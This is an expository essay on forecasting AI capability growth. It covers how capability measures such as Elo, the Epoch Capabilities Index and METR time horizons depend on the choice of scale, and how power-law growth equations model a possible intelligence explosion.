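# Modelling the growth of intelligence without modelling the hardware and algorithms beneath it

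## What it would mean to model intelligence on its own

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often choose a single number to represent how capable AI systems are, plot it against the date and extend the rising curve. The number is based on what the systems can do, and the chart leaves out the chips, programs and training data behind that performance. Whether a forecaster can safely omit them depends on what the curve is for, and people who argue about such curves often want them for different purposes.

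An early argument about self-improving machines went from one level of ability to a higher one, with no premise about hardware or programming. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on repetition, with each system building a successor that is better than it at building machines.

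In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) made the omission explicit. He listed several ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about, including scanning human brains into computers, building programs that learn from experience, and letting programs evolve. He wrote that many of his considerations "should be independent of the realized path", but in the same sentence he assumed a particular path, in which a society of software agents is intelligent enough to construct the next, more intelligent generation.

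### The measure, the substrate and two kinds of model

An intelligence measure is a number that rates a system by what it can do. A chess rating, for example, is based on a player's wins and losses. The measure's trajectory is its values over time, such as the ratings of successive versions of a phone's chess app over ten years. Measures used for general AI systems include the time horizon (the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human) and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many tests.

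The substrate is whatever realises the capability. It has three layers, and the chess app has all of them:

- Hardware. The same app on a newer phone examines more positions per second and plays better.
- Algorithms and data. An update that discards bad moves sooner, or that adds a larger library of openings, improves the play of an old phone.
- Functional principles, meaning the general way in which a program gets its ability. One chess program looks ahead through millions of possible continuations. Another relies mostly on patterns that it has learnt from earlier games.

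A rating of 2,500 is compatible with many combinations of these, and someone who knows only the rating cannot tell which combination produced it.

Either a trend model or an input model can forecast the app's rating. A trend model, which economists call a reduced-form model, predicts a measure from its own past values and the date. If the app has gained 50 points a year for ten years, a simple trend model adds another 50 for next year. An input model, which economists call a structural model, predicts the measure from its causes. For the app, it would use how much faster the next phone will be, how many points a doubling of speed adds, and how many programmers are working on the app.

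The trend model needs only a series and a rule for extending it. The input model needs a forecast for every input and an estimate of what each one contributes, and a mistake in any of these passes into the result. But the input model can estimate what happens to the rating if next year's phone has the same processor as this year's, which the trend model can't do because it has no variable for the processor.

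### Three kinds of independence

Someone who proposes to model intelligence independently of its substrate may be making any of three claims:

- Independence of definition: one can state the measure without saying how the system works.
- Independence of prediction: the past values of the measure suffice to forecast the coming ones.
- Independence of dynamics: two systems at the same level have the same future, whatever realises that level.

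The definition of intelligence is the easiest part to make independent of hardware and algorithms. Hutter adopts a measure based on performance alone, "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It gives every agent a number between zero and one, which is the agent's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. The definition doesn't refer to silicon, neurons or code, so in principle the same scale covers a person, a dog and a program.

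Defining intelligence without reference to its inputs is still a choice, and some researchers define it differently. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently. As Ord explains, measuring intelligence on this view means measuring capability per unit of input, where the inputs may include training data, built-in knowledge and computation. Anyone who adopts this definition has to count the inputs before giving a score. Speed raises a similar difficulty. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent. The two would score the same on an untimed test but might not on a timed one, where even a single program can score differently on different chips.

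The other two claims concern the future, and neither implies the other. For tides, independence of prediction holds, because a long record of the water level in a harbour is enough to predict next week's high water without any theory of the moon. But independence of dynamics fails, because the water passes three metres both on its way up and on its way down, so the level alone does not determine whether it will rise or fall next.

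The reverse can happen too. Suppose that every hiker's pace on a mountain path depends only on altitude. Two hikers at the same height then have the same climb ahead of them, which is independence of dynamics. But a record of their pace up to 1,000 metres can't be used to predict their pace on a cliff at 1,200. Anyone who writes a closed growth equation, in which a measure's rate of growth depends only on its present level, makes the same kind of assumption about intelligence and still has to learn how fast the measure grows at levels that no system has reached.

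### Two developers with the same score

Agreeing on a definition of intelligence settles little, as an invented example shows. Two developers, Ashby and Barlow, each have a system that scores 100 this year on the same test. Ashby got there by quadrupling its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) every year, and it has ordered the chips for the next increase. Barlow did the same until last year, when it ran out of money for chips. Its researchers then found a better training method, worth as much as a fourfold increase in compute, but they have no second one in sight. Each fourfold increase, or its equivalent, adds 20 points.

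| Year | Ashby's compute | Ashby's score | Barlow's compute | Barlow's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 60 | 4 | 60 |
| 3 | 16 | 80 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 (now) | 64 | 100 | 16 | 100 |
| 5 | 256 | 120 | 16 | 100 |

An examiner can grade both systems without knowing about either company's chips, so independence of definition holds. Independence of dynamics fails, because two systems at 100 have different futures. Independence of prediction also fails, because the two scores have the same past, so any trend model that predicts 120 for Ashby next year must predict 120 for Barlow too. If Barlow had stayed at 80 for several years before its single jump, a careful forecaster might have noticed something odd in the series. But a change in the inputs need not show up in the score before it takes effect.

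Combining all the inputs into one total does not help either. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, is 64 for both developers in year 4, but a forecaster needs to know which of the two factors has been growing and whether it can grow again. An input model can include that information and other possibilities that the table leaves out, such as Ashby copying Barlow's method and gaining a further 20 points.

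Defenders of trend models can fairly reply that forecasters mostly care about the best system in the world, and the best score in the table rises without a break from 40 to 60, 80, 100 and 120. When many developers pursue different routes, one dead end need not show in the overall curve. This reply works as long as the dead ends don't share a cause. If Barlow had stopped because nobody could obtain more chips, Ashby would have stopped too, and the best score would have stayed at 100.

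Hutter found the same dependence in his imagined society of software agents. If its computing resources stay fixed, he finds an intelligence explosion implausible, even with better algorithms. If the resources grow but only add more inhabitants, each individual's intelligence stays bounded. If they speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change. He expects competition to drive individual intelligence upwards only where each agent gets more computation to itself. Hutter calls some of these scenarios caricatures and gives no growth equations for them, so they are of little use as forecasts. But they show that Hutter, who had hoped to set the path aside, had to specify the hardware and its use as soon as he asked what would happen next.

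Two systems with equal scores may also be close to different limits. Ord distinguishes between the ceilings on separate layers of the substrate. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may make poor use of the computation it gets, and training data may be missing for whole areas of skill.

### What multiple realisability supports

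Multiple realisability, the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, can seem to justify ignoring the substrate altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces its use in the philosophy of mind to Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 attacked the theory that every kind of mental state is identical with some kind of brain state. Mammals, birds and octopuses all seem capable of pain, but their nervous systems differ greatly, and it is very unlikely that pain is the same physical-chemical state in all of them. Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Functionalists identify such a state by its causes and effects. Computers supplied an analogy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* notes that no single physical process takes place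 in all the possible hardware that can carry out a "copy" operation.

This supports independence of definition. If a brain, a search program and a neural network can have the same ability, then we can grade them all with one test. Ashby's and Barlow's systems are a modest example, since they perform equally well with different combinations of chips and methods. Their different futures are not evidence against multiple realisability, because that thesis does not concern how fast developers can produce better systems.

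A functional state in Putnam's sense helps determine what a system does next, for systems whose entire functional organisation is the same. A test score is far coarser, since two systems can reach 100 by passing different questions. Next year's score also belongs to a new system that the developer has not yet built.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, made the bolder claim that useful generalisations often cover events with nothing physical in common. His example was Gresham's law, the rule in economics that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. No natural category of physics covers all these transactions, yet Gresham's law, if true, applies to every one of them. A law of this sort for the growth of intelligence would make independence of dynamics attainable. Fodor's argument allows for such laws, but establishing that one exists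 requires evidence about AI.

Fodor also expected these laws to have exceptions, and explained why. Suppose that, by some law, state S1 leads to state S2. Various physical states can realise S1, and each normally leads, by its own physical law, to a state that realises S2. An exception occurs when one realiser of S1 has no such connection, and the explanation then lies at the lower level. Barlow is such a case. Let S1 be "scores 100 after three yearly gains of 20" and S2 be "scores 120 a year later". Ashby's chip orders connect S1 to S2, but Barlow has nothing that does, which an analyst can discover only by looking at its inputs.

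Some philosophers doubt that very different realisers share many laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that Lawrence Shapiro posed in 2000. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so they are not different realisations in any sense that matters. Devices that do work in different ways have few laws in common beyond "numbingly dull" ones, such as the law that every mousetrap can catch mice. If Shapiro is right, the more two AI systems differ in how they work, the less reason there is to expect them to improve at the same pace.

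Temperature is a harder case for Shapiro. In a gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, while in a solid it has to do with the vibrations of molecules held in place by a lattice. Yet the laws of heat that hold for both are far from dull. A sealed tin of water and a block of iron of the same weight, both at 80 degrees, will cool to room temperature if left on a kitchen table. They will generally take different times, and calculating those times from physical principles requires the heat capacity of each material, which a single thermometer reading does not contain. A run of earlier readings would allow a decent estimate without it, provided the surroundings stay the same.

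## How the choice of scale changes the growth curve

A degree is the same step in temperature anywhere on the scale, so if a tin of water cools from 80 degrees to 60 in one hour and from 60 to 48 in the next, its cooling has slowed. People who describe AI progress as speeding up or slowing down assume that points on a capability measure are also equal steps. But many measures guarantee only that a higher number means a better system.

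### Ranks, distances and ratios

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so any renumbering that preserves the order works equally well. An interval scale has equal steps, so we can say that one gain was twice as large as another. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so we can say that one system has twice as much of something as another. Celsius is an interval scale because its zero is only the freezing point of water, while Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero.

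A scale that only ranks systems is enough to show that this year's best system beats last year's. Showing that progress is speeding up requires a scale with equal steps, because it means comparing two gains. Showing that capability doubles every year also requires a true zero.

Ashby, the invented developer with chips on order, scored 40, 60, 80 and 100 in four successive years. Its examiner could publish the results in other forms without changing the rank of any system:

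| Year | Score | 2^(score/20) | log2(score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 5.32 |
| 2 | 60 | 8 | 5.91 |
| 3 | 80 | 16 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 100 | 32 | 6.64 |

The scores rise in a straight line, the powers of two double every year, and the logarithms rise more and more slowly. Ashby's systems are the same in all three columns. An analyst needs a reason to prefer one column before calling the systems' progress steady, exponential or slowing.

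*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that none of the usual measures gives equal steps in capability. For example, a pupil with six right answers out of ten on a mathematics test has 1.5 times as many right answers as a pupil with four, but the teacher wants to know about their ability, and nobody has a formula for converting right answers into ability. If the teacher compares odds instead, the first pupil's odds of a right answer are 3 to 2 and the second's are 2 to 3, which makes the first 2.25 times as good. The test is decent evidence that the first pupil is better, but the teacher can't tell from it whether to prefer 2.25 or 1.5.

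### One chess record, three curves

Games come closest to having a natural scale, because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning at chess. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests, gives each player a strength and sets the odds of one player beating another equal to the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 300 wins three games against a player of strength 100 for every one lost. Elo ratings, as Ord points out, are the logarithm of this strength, with arbitrary constants that keep the numbers close to those of an earlier rating system:

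difference in Elo = 400 × log10(ratio of strengths)

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 100 points means odds of 10^(1/4), or about 1.78 to 1. Suppose that a program gains 100 points a year and keeps playing an opponent who never improves. Leaving draws aside, its results look like this:

| Year | Elo | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 50% |
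| 1 | 2,600 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 2 | 2,700 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 3 | 2,800 | 5.62 | 85% |
| 4 | 2,900 | 10.00 | 91% |

The chess program's rating rises linearly, while its odds of winning grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Its chance of winning rises by 14 percentage points in the first year but only 6 in the fourth, and it can never pass 100%. Ord complains that some papers contrast chess with other fields by saying that chess programs improve only linearly, when the same games could also be described as showing exponential improvement.

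The choice of scale also affects any growth equation. If S is the program's strength and E its Elo rating, its growth satisfies both dS/dt = 0.58 × S and dE/dt = 100. The yearly gain in strength is larger for better programs, while the yearly gain in Elo is the same however good the program already is.

Strength can reasonably be called a ratio scale of winning. Its zero is a player who always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent. But a chess engine that never loses to a human would have infinite strength relative to the human, and few people would call it infinitely better at chess. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* attributes much of that dominance to the engines' lack of clear mistakes, which is only part of playing well. Outside games, strength is an even worse measure of how much better one system is than another.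 A model might beat another on a broad coding test with odds of 1,000 to 1, but it wouldn't therefore be a thousand times better at a programmer's work, since most of that work has no opponent.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its distances

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies much the same mathematics to tests. In effect, each model's opponents are benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to test their systems. The index exists because a single benchmark is informative for only a few years. In a table from Epoch AI, the first version of GPT-4 solves 92% of the school-level problems in GSM8K but 1% of the competition problems in a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier. GPT-5 solves 87% of the competition problems. A chart of either benchmark alone would miss most of the difference in ability between weak and strong models. The index includes 41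 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

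A single calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores alone, by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of results. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so the calculation relies on overlaps. If one model has taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, its two scores help to establish how much harder the second is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the original version from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so they had scores for about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

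Neither the original calculation nor the current one uses a model's release date or the compute that went into it. This matters for forecasting because it let Ho and colleagues report the roughly straight-line rise in the leading models' capability over time as a finding rather than an assumption.

The formula depends only on differences between C and D, so adding the same number to every C and D doesn't change its predictions. Neither does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. The zero and unit are therefore arbitrary. Epoch sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues used a different convention, under which GPT-4 had 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. GPT-5 is about 19% above GPT-4 on Epoch's present scale and 66% above it on the older one, but these percentages are meaningless because they depend on where the zero is set. Relative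 distances are much more consistent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a fifth of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on both scales.

In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry moved the index to a Bayesian model. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The original method searched for the single set of values with the smallest squared errors, while the Bayesian one produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI says each model's published ECI is the average of its range, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value. Each benchmark also has its own level of noise. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because their values are fixed by definition, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

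The revision gives more detail about the uncertainty of the estimates, but the distances between ECI scores still come from the logistic curve in the formula. With ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 51% is worth about 0.2 ECI points, and going from 98% to 99% is worth more than 3, about 18 times as much. Neither the logistic curve nor the cumulative normal curve is obviously the correct one, and if Epoch used the latter, the second gain would be worth only about 11 times as much as the first.

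*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* concedes that the choice of scale mostly affects fine detail, such as the gap between two successive releases from one developer. Its stronger objection is to the assumption that benchmark curves differ only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than a ranking. Benchmark writers also aim their questions at the models of the day, and *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the ECI's own formula to illustrate the trade-off they face. Questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply within a narrow range, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range more noisily.

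If models improve at a constant pace while test writers turn to benchmarks that separate models more sharply, scores on the new benchmarks will climb faster. An analyst then has to decide how much of the climb is due to the models. The formula can estimate this only because it assumes that all benchmarks share a common curve shape. The essay reports that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and suggests that this may explain part of an apparent acceleration in 2024, though it calls the evidence far from conclusive. The explanation is still worth taking seriously, because 2024 also brought both models trained to reason at length and many new tests of reasoning, and the index has no independent measure with which to separate their effects.

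### Where one axis fails

Every benchmark's curve in the ECI rises with capability, so a test-taker with a higher C should do better on every benchmark. This sometimes fails for real test-takers, and it fails badly when people are compared with AI models. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Whichever group has the higher C, the formula wrongly predicts that it will do better on both the puzzles and the science questions.

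In August 2026 a group of researchers outside Epoch dealt with this by giving each test-taker four scores. They named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model works through by itself) and legacy question answering (mostly older tests). Each benchmark depends on the four skills to different degrees. The best models score higher on the science axis than every group of people, including committees of experts, although this may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. Human experts still lead on fluid intelligence.

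The extra axes were hard to estimate. Scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and at first repeated runs of the calculation settled on different answers, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and they nudged each new release in a family of models above its predecessor, by more when more time had passed between the two. Because the nudge depends on time, an upward trend in these values over time partly reflects the assumption, which isn't true of the ECI. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs put the human groups in somewhat different positions.

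A growth curve for intelligence as a whole also requires combining the four numbers into one, which means deciding how much a gain in science counts relative to a gain in fluid intelligence. Ord observes that researchers do not agree on such weights.

### From success rates to minutes

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, avoids abstract points by using minutes. It first times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate against the length of the task:

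chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and a sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes. Users who need greater reliability can look at the 80% horizon, which is always shorter and is a quarter of the 50% horizon when a = 1.

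The time horizon comes from nearly the same formula as the ECI. Unlike the ECI, it looks like a ratio scale, because minutes have a true zero and equal steps. But if we write the ratio t/h as a difference of logarithms, we get the logistic curve again, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* shows that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks that it completes, so steady gains in the number of completed tasks appear as exponential growth in minutes.

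Ho and colleagues found a similar relation between the two measures. They fitted a line from their capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with both measures and keeping the rest as a check. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. On their scale, one more unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on a chart of the ECI and a steep exponential on a chart of time horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of the horizon before looking for changes of pace, because this puts progress on a roughly linear scale.

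Measuring capability in minutes leads to odd results. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so on this scale one new version added more capability than the whole earlier history of AI. Counted in doublings, the step from 293 to 719 is about 1.3, while the climb from one minute to 293 took more than eight. Counting in doublings is closer to how most users would describe the change.

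Task length in minutes may be a better scale for forecasting economic value. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can take over a task twice as long may well save its user twice as much money. The exponential curve could therefore be the right one for such a forecast, even if it exaggerates the growth of anything we would call intelligence.

A model's time horizon depends on both the model and the speed of the people METR times on the tasks. If those people all worked twice as fast, every task would be half as long and every horizon would halve. The doubling time would stay the same, because halving every horizon doesn't change the ratios between them. But if they saved a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, the shape of the curve would change.

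### How a perfect score becomes infinite

A simple model of errors shows what can happen to such a scale at its upper end. Suppose a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work. If it gets through one minute safely with probability p, it gets through t minutes with probability p^t. Its 50% horizon is the t at which p^t equals one half, which is log(0.5) / log(p).

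| Success per minute | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 99.9% | 693 minutes | 223 minutes |
| 99.99% | 6,931 minutes | 2,231 minutes |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Reliability rises by 0.9 percentage points from the first row to the second and by only 0.09 from the second to the third, but the horizon grows tenfold both times. Real systems may not fail at a constant rate, and some recover from their mistakes, but the arithmetic shows how small gains in reliability near 100% can produce huge gains in task length.

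Steady engineering can also produce an explosive curve. Suppose the error rate falls by the same amount every year, from 1% a minute to 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.2% and finally zero. The horizon rises from 69 minutes to 86, 115, 173 and 346, and in the fifth year it becomes infinite. A forecaster who saw only the horizons would see growth accelerating towards infinity at a definite date, even though the engineers had made the same modest improvement each year. If they had halved the error rate each year instead, the horizon would have roughly doubled each year and never become infinite.

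Hutter made the same point in 2012 with a rule for converting one measure into another. His example is a world in which the only activity is chess. The perfect strategy is to search every line of play to the end of the game, although no computer could do this. Suppose that strategy has an intelligence of 1 and the best available program at time t has intelligence I = t. Progress is then steady and stops at 1. If the same programs are measured by 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.5 gets 2, one at 0.9 gets 10, one at 0.99 gets 100, and the value goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter thought that the original scale was more plausible and that no real intelligence explosion would have taken place. The conversion also has an ordinary use in engineering, since if I is the chance of getting through a minute without a mistake, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of minutes up to the first mistake.

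### What survives a change of scale

So far the scale has settled almost everything about the shape of growth. Ord asks whether any statement about the shape holds for all reasonable scales. He separates two kinds of very fast growth. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Singular growth goes further and reaches infinity at a finite date. Taking logarithms can remove the first but never the second:

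| Growth of A | Growth of log A |
|---|---|
| e^t: exponential | t: linear |
| e^(e^t): super-exponential | e^t: exponential |
| 1/(1 − t): infinite at t = 1 | −log(1 − t): infinite at t = 1 |

If A passes every finite level before some date, log A does too, though it takes longer to reach any given level. Ord calls two measures similar when the unlimited growth of either implies the unlimited growth of the other. Similar measures become infinite at the same date, if they do at all, so an analyst who asks only whether growth is singular can use either a measure or its logarithm. Chess strength and Elo are similar in this sense. So are the ECI and the time horizon, if the relation that Ho and colleagues found holds at levels no system has reached.

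An intelligence score I that stops at 1 is not similar to 1/(1 − I), and a success rate is not similar to a time between failures. For such cases, Ord borrows a distinction from physics between infinities that come from the choice of coordinates and those that do not. Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained an infinity at the hole's outer boundary and another at its centre. Physicists took decades to establish that only the one at the outer boundary came from the coordinates. An infinite time between failures is likewise an artefact of the measure, because it means only that the success rate has reached 100%.

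The ECI can produce the same kind of artefact because, as Epoch AI notes, it has no maximum. Under its formula, a model that scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI should be about 33 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 100% should be infinitely far above it. Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9% before it runs the calculation. It says it does this because the statistical distribution it uses can't produce exact zeros and ones, but the cap also keeps one perfect result from implying unlimited capability.

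Ord considers the time horizon a poor tool for detecting an intelligence explosion because even an infinite horizon would mean only that a system never fails at the kind of tasks METR uses. The system might still learn poorly from experience, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Another system might do the same tasks with much less computation. Ord is equally wary of effective compute, since a system with an unlimited amount of it might still do badly in fields where nobody can check the quality of an answer automatically.

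His result is less useful for the charts that forecasters have. Whether growth is singular depends on its entire future course, and every value on a chart is finite. People use charts to claim that progress is steady, exponential or accelerating, and whether those claims hold depends on the scale.

### Definitions that leave the inputs out, and one that can't

The definition of intelligence seemed the easiest part to separate from hardware and algorithms. The measure Hutter uses, which he developed with Shane Legg in 2007, shows what complete separation requires. It defines an agent's intelligence as the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all computable environments. V is the reward the agent can be expected to collect in an environment, scaled to keep the total between zero and one. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so an environment whose program is ten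 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

The definition is independent of the substrate because two agents that always behave alike get the same number, even if one needs far more computation. The best possible agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, is not computable, so no real machine can reach the top of the scale. The value of K also depends on the choice of programming language, so someone still has to choose the weights. Nobody can calculate K for every environment, so forecasters cannot plot the measure.

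It also leaves open what distances on the scale mean. Hutter doesn't know whether humans are near the bottom, with room for an explosion above them, or already close to the top. He adds that a tiny numerical advantage might decide which of two advanced agents survives, as a fraction of a second can decide a race. Steps of the same size could then have very different consequences.

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so any measure of it must include the inputs. A crude version divides a system's test score by its training compute. For Ashby, one of the two invented developers, the values over the four years are 40, 15, 5 and 1.6. By this measure Ashby's systems have become less intelligent every year, because its compute grew much faster than its score. Barlow's values are 40, 15, 5 and 6.3, with the rise coming in the year of its new training method.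 Both developers score 100 on the test this year, but Barlow's ratio is about four times Ashby's.

Dividing output by compute also makes the choice of scale matter, because division requires a scale with a true zero. If the examiner published scores on a scale that quadruples with every 20 points, Ashby's output per unit of compute would be the same in all four years, so whether its efficiency collapsed or held steady depends on a convention for reporting test scores.

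### Which system earned the score

Even to measure pure performance, we have to decide where the system ends. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's actions. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working context, the material it has in view at any moment.

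The model was the same, so the difference doesn't come from progress over time or a larger training run. The size of the difference again depends on the scale. It is 37 percentage points, but if we treat the scores as success rates, the odds of success rise from about 1.7:1 to 999:1, a nearly 600-fold increase.

The two results measure different things. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models because it gives every developer's model the same support. Someone who wants to know what GPT-6 Astra can do for a user with good software around it has reason to look at the higher figure. To plot a trend, though, a forecaster has to apply one rule throughout. Using the standard harness for earlier models and the other for GPT-6 Astra would count the effect of the software as growth in the models.

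Broader indices contain the same mixture. Ho and colleagues took some scores from outside sources that generally did not use the same supporting software for every model. Scores also depend on how much computation a model may use to answer. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an ECI of 138.1 in its ordinary setting and 142.5 when it can write up to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning before answering. Its score on the mock olympiad qualifier rises from 36% to 78%. An examiner can still define the test without mentioning chips or training methods, but has to specify how much reasoning the model may do and what software it may use.

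## Growth equations that contain only the measure itself

A forecaster who has chosen a measure of intelligence can try to model it with a closed growth equation, in which the measure's rate of growth depends only on its current level. This form suits Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and it has so few terms that a reader can see which assumption produces which result.

### The power-law equation

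Most models of this kind take the form

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is the measure, k sets the pace, and r determines how the rate of growth changes as A rises. Doubling A multiplies its rate of growth by 2^r. If r is 1, the rate doubles too, so A grows by the same percentage in every period, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, percentage growth slows down as A rises, and if r is above 1, it speeds up.

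With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the solution is e^t when r = 1 and (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)) otherwise:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.19 | 7.39 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 13.8 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 9 | 29 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 58 | 148 | infinite |

At time 1, the values for r = 0.9 and r = 1.2 differ by less than a fifth, but at time 4 the value for r = 1.2 is more than a hundred times the value for r = 0.9.

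With r = 1.2, A becomes infinite at a definite date because each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. The first takes 0.65 units of time, the second 0.56 and the third 0.49, and infinitely many doublings take 5 units in total. With r = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, so A eventually passes every level but is finite at every date.

With these starting values, the singularity occurs at time 1/(r − 1), which is 5 for r = 1.2, 10 for r = 1.1 and 20 for r = 1.05, so a small error in r can change the date a lot. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real measure to become infinite. He treats the date as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before then, but says the equation might still describe a very large rise in capability up to that point.

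Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, tried to model an explosion using only the level of AI, A, and the intelligence of the engineer who improves it, I. While humans do the engineering, I is constant and dA/dt = k × I × A, so AI grows exponentially. Once A reaches I, AI becomes the engineer and dA/dt = k × A². Kendiukhov illustrated this with processor performance, assuming that it doubles every 18 months and that human intelligence was 100 times the level of AI in 2019. The first stage then lasts about ten years and the second a little over two, with A becoming infinite around 2030. If the human lead were ten times larger, the date would move by only five years.

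That robustness depends on r jumping from 1 to 2 when AI takes over, which no data from the first stage can confirm. The engineer's intelligence is constant during that stage, so the data contain no information about how a more intelligent engineer would affect the pace. Kendiukhov acknowledges this, noting that for any assumed I and growth rate, some value of k fits. The illustration also takes its growth rate from hardware, although the model was supposed to show what intelligence can do through its internal dynamics.

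### The condition for reaching infinity

The power law is only one possible rule. Ord writes the general case as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function of the present level. The time needed for a small gain in A is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that level, f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A0 gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity

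If f is positive at every level from A0 upwards and the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A^1.2 and A0 = 1, the integral is 5, as in the table. For f(A) = A and the same A0, the integral up to any level is the logarithm of that level, which grows without limit, so exponential growth never becomes infinite.

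When f is a power law, any growth faster than exponential makes A infinite in finite time. Other functions allow faster-than-exponential growth without this singularity. If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though very slowly, so A stays finite at every finite time. The solution is a double exponential, A0^(e^t).

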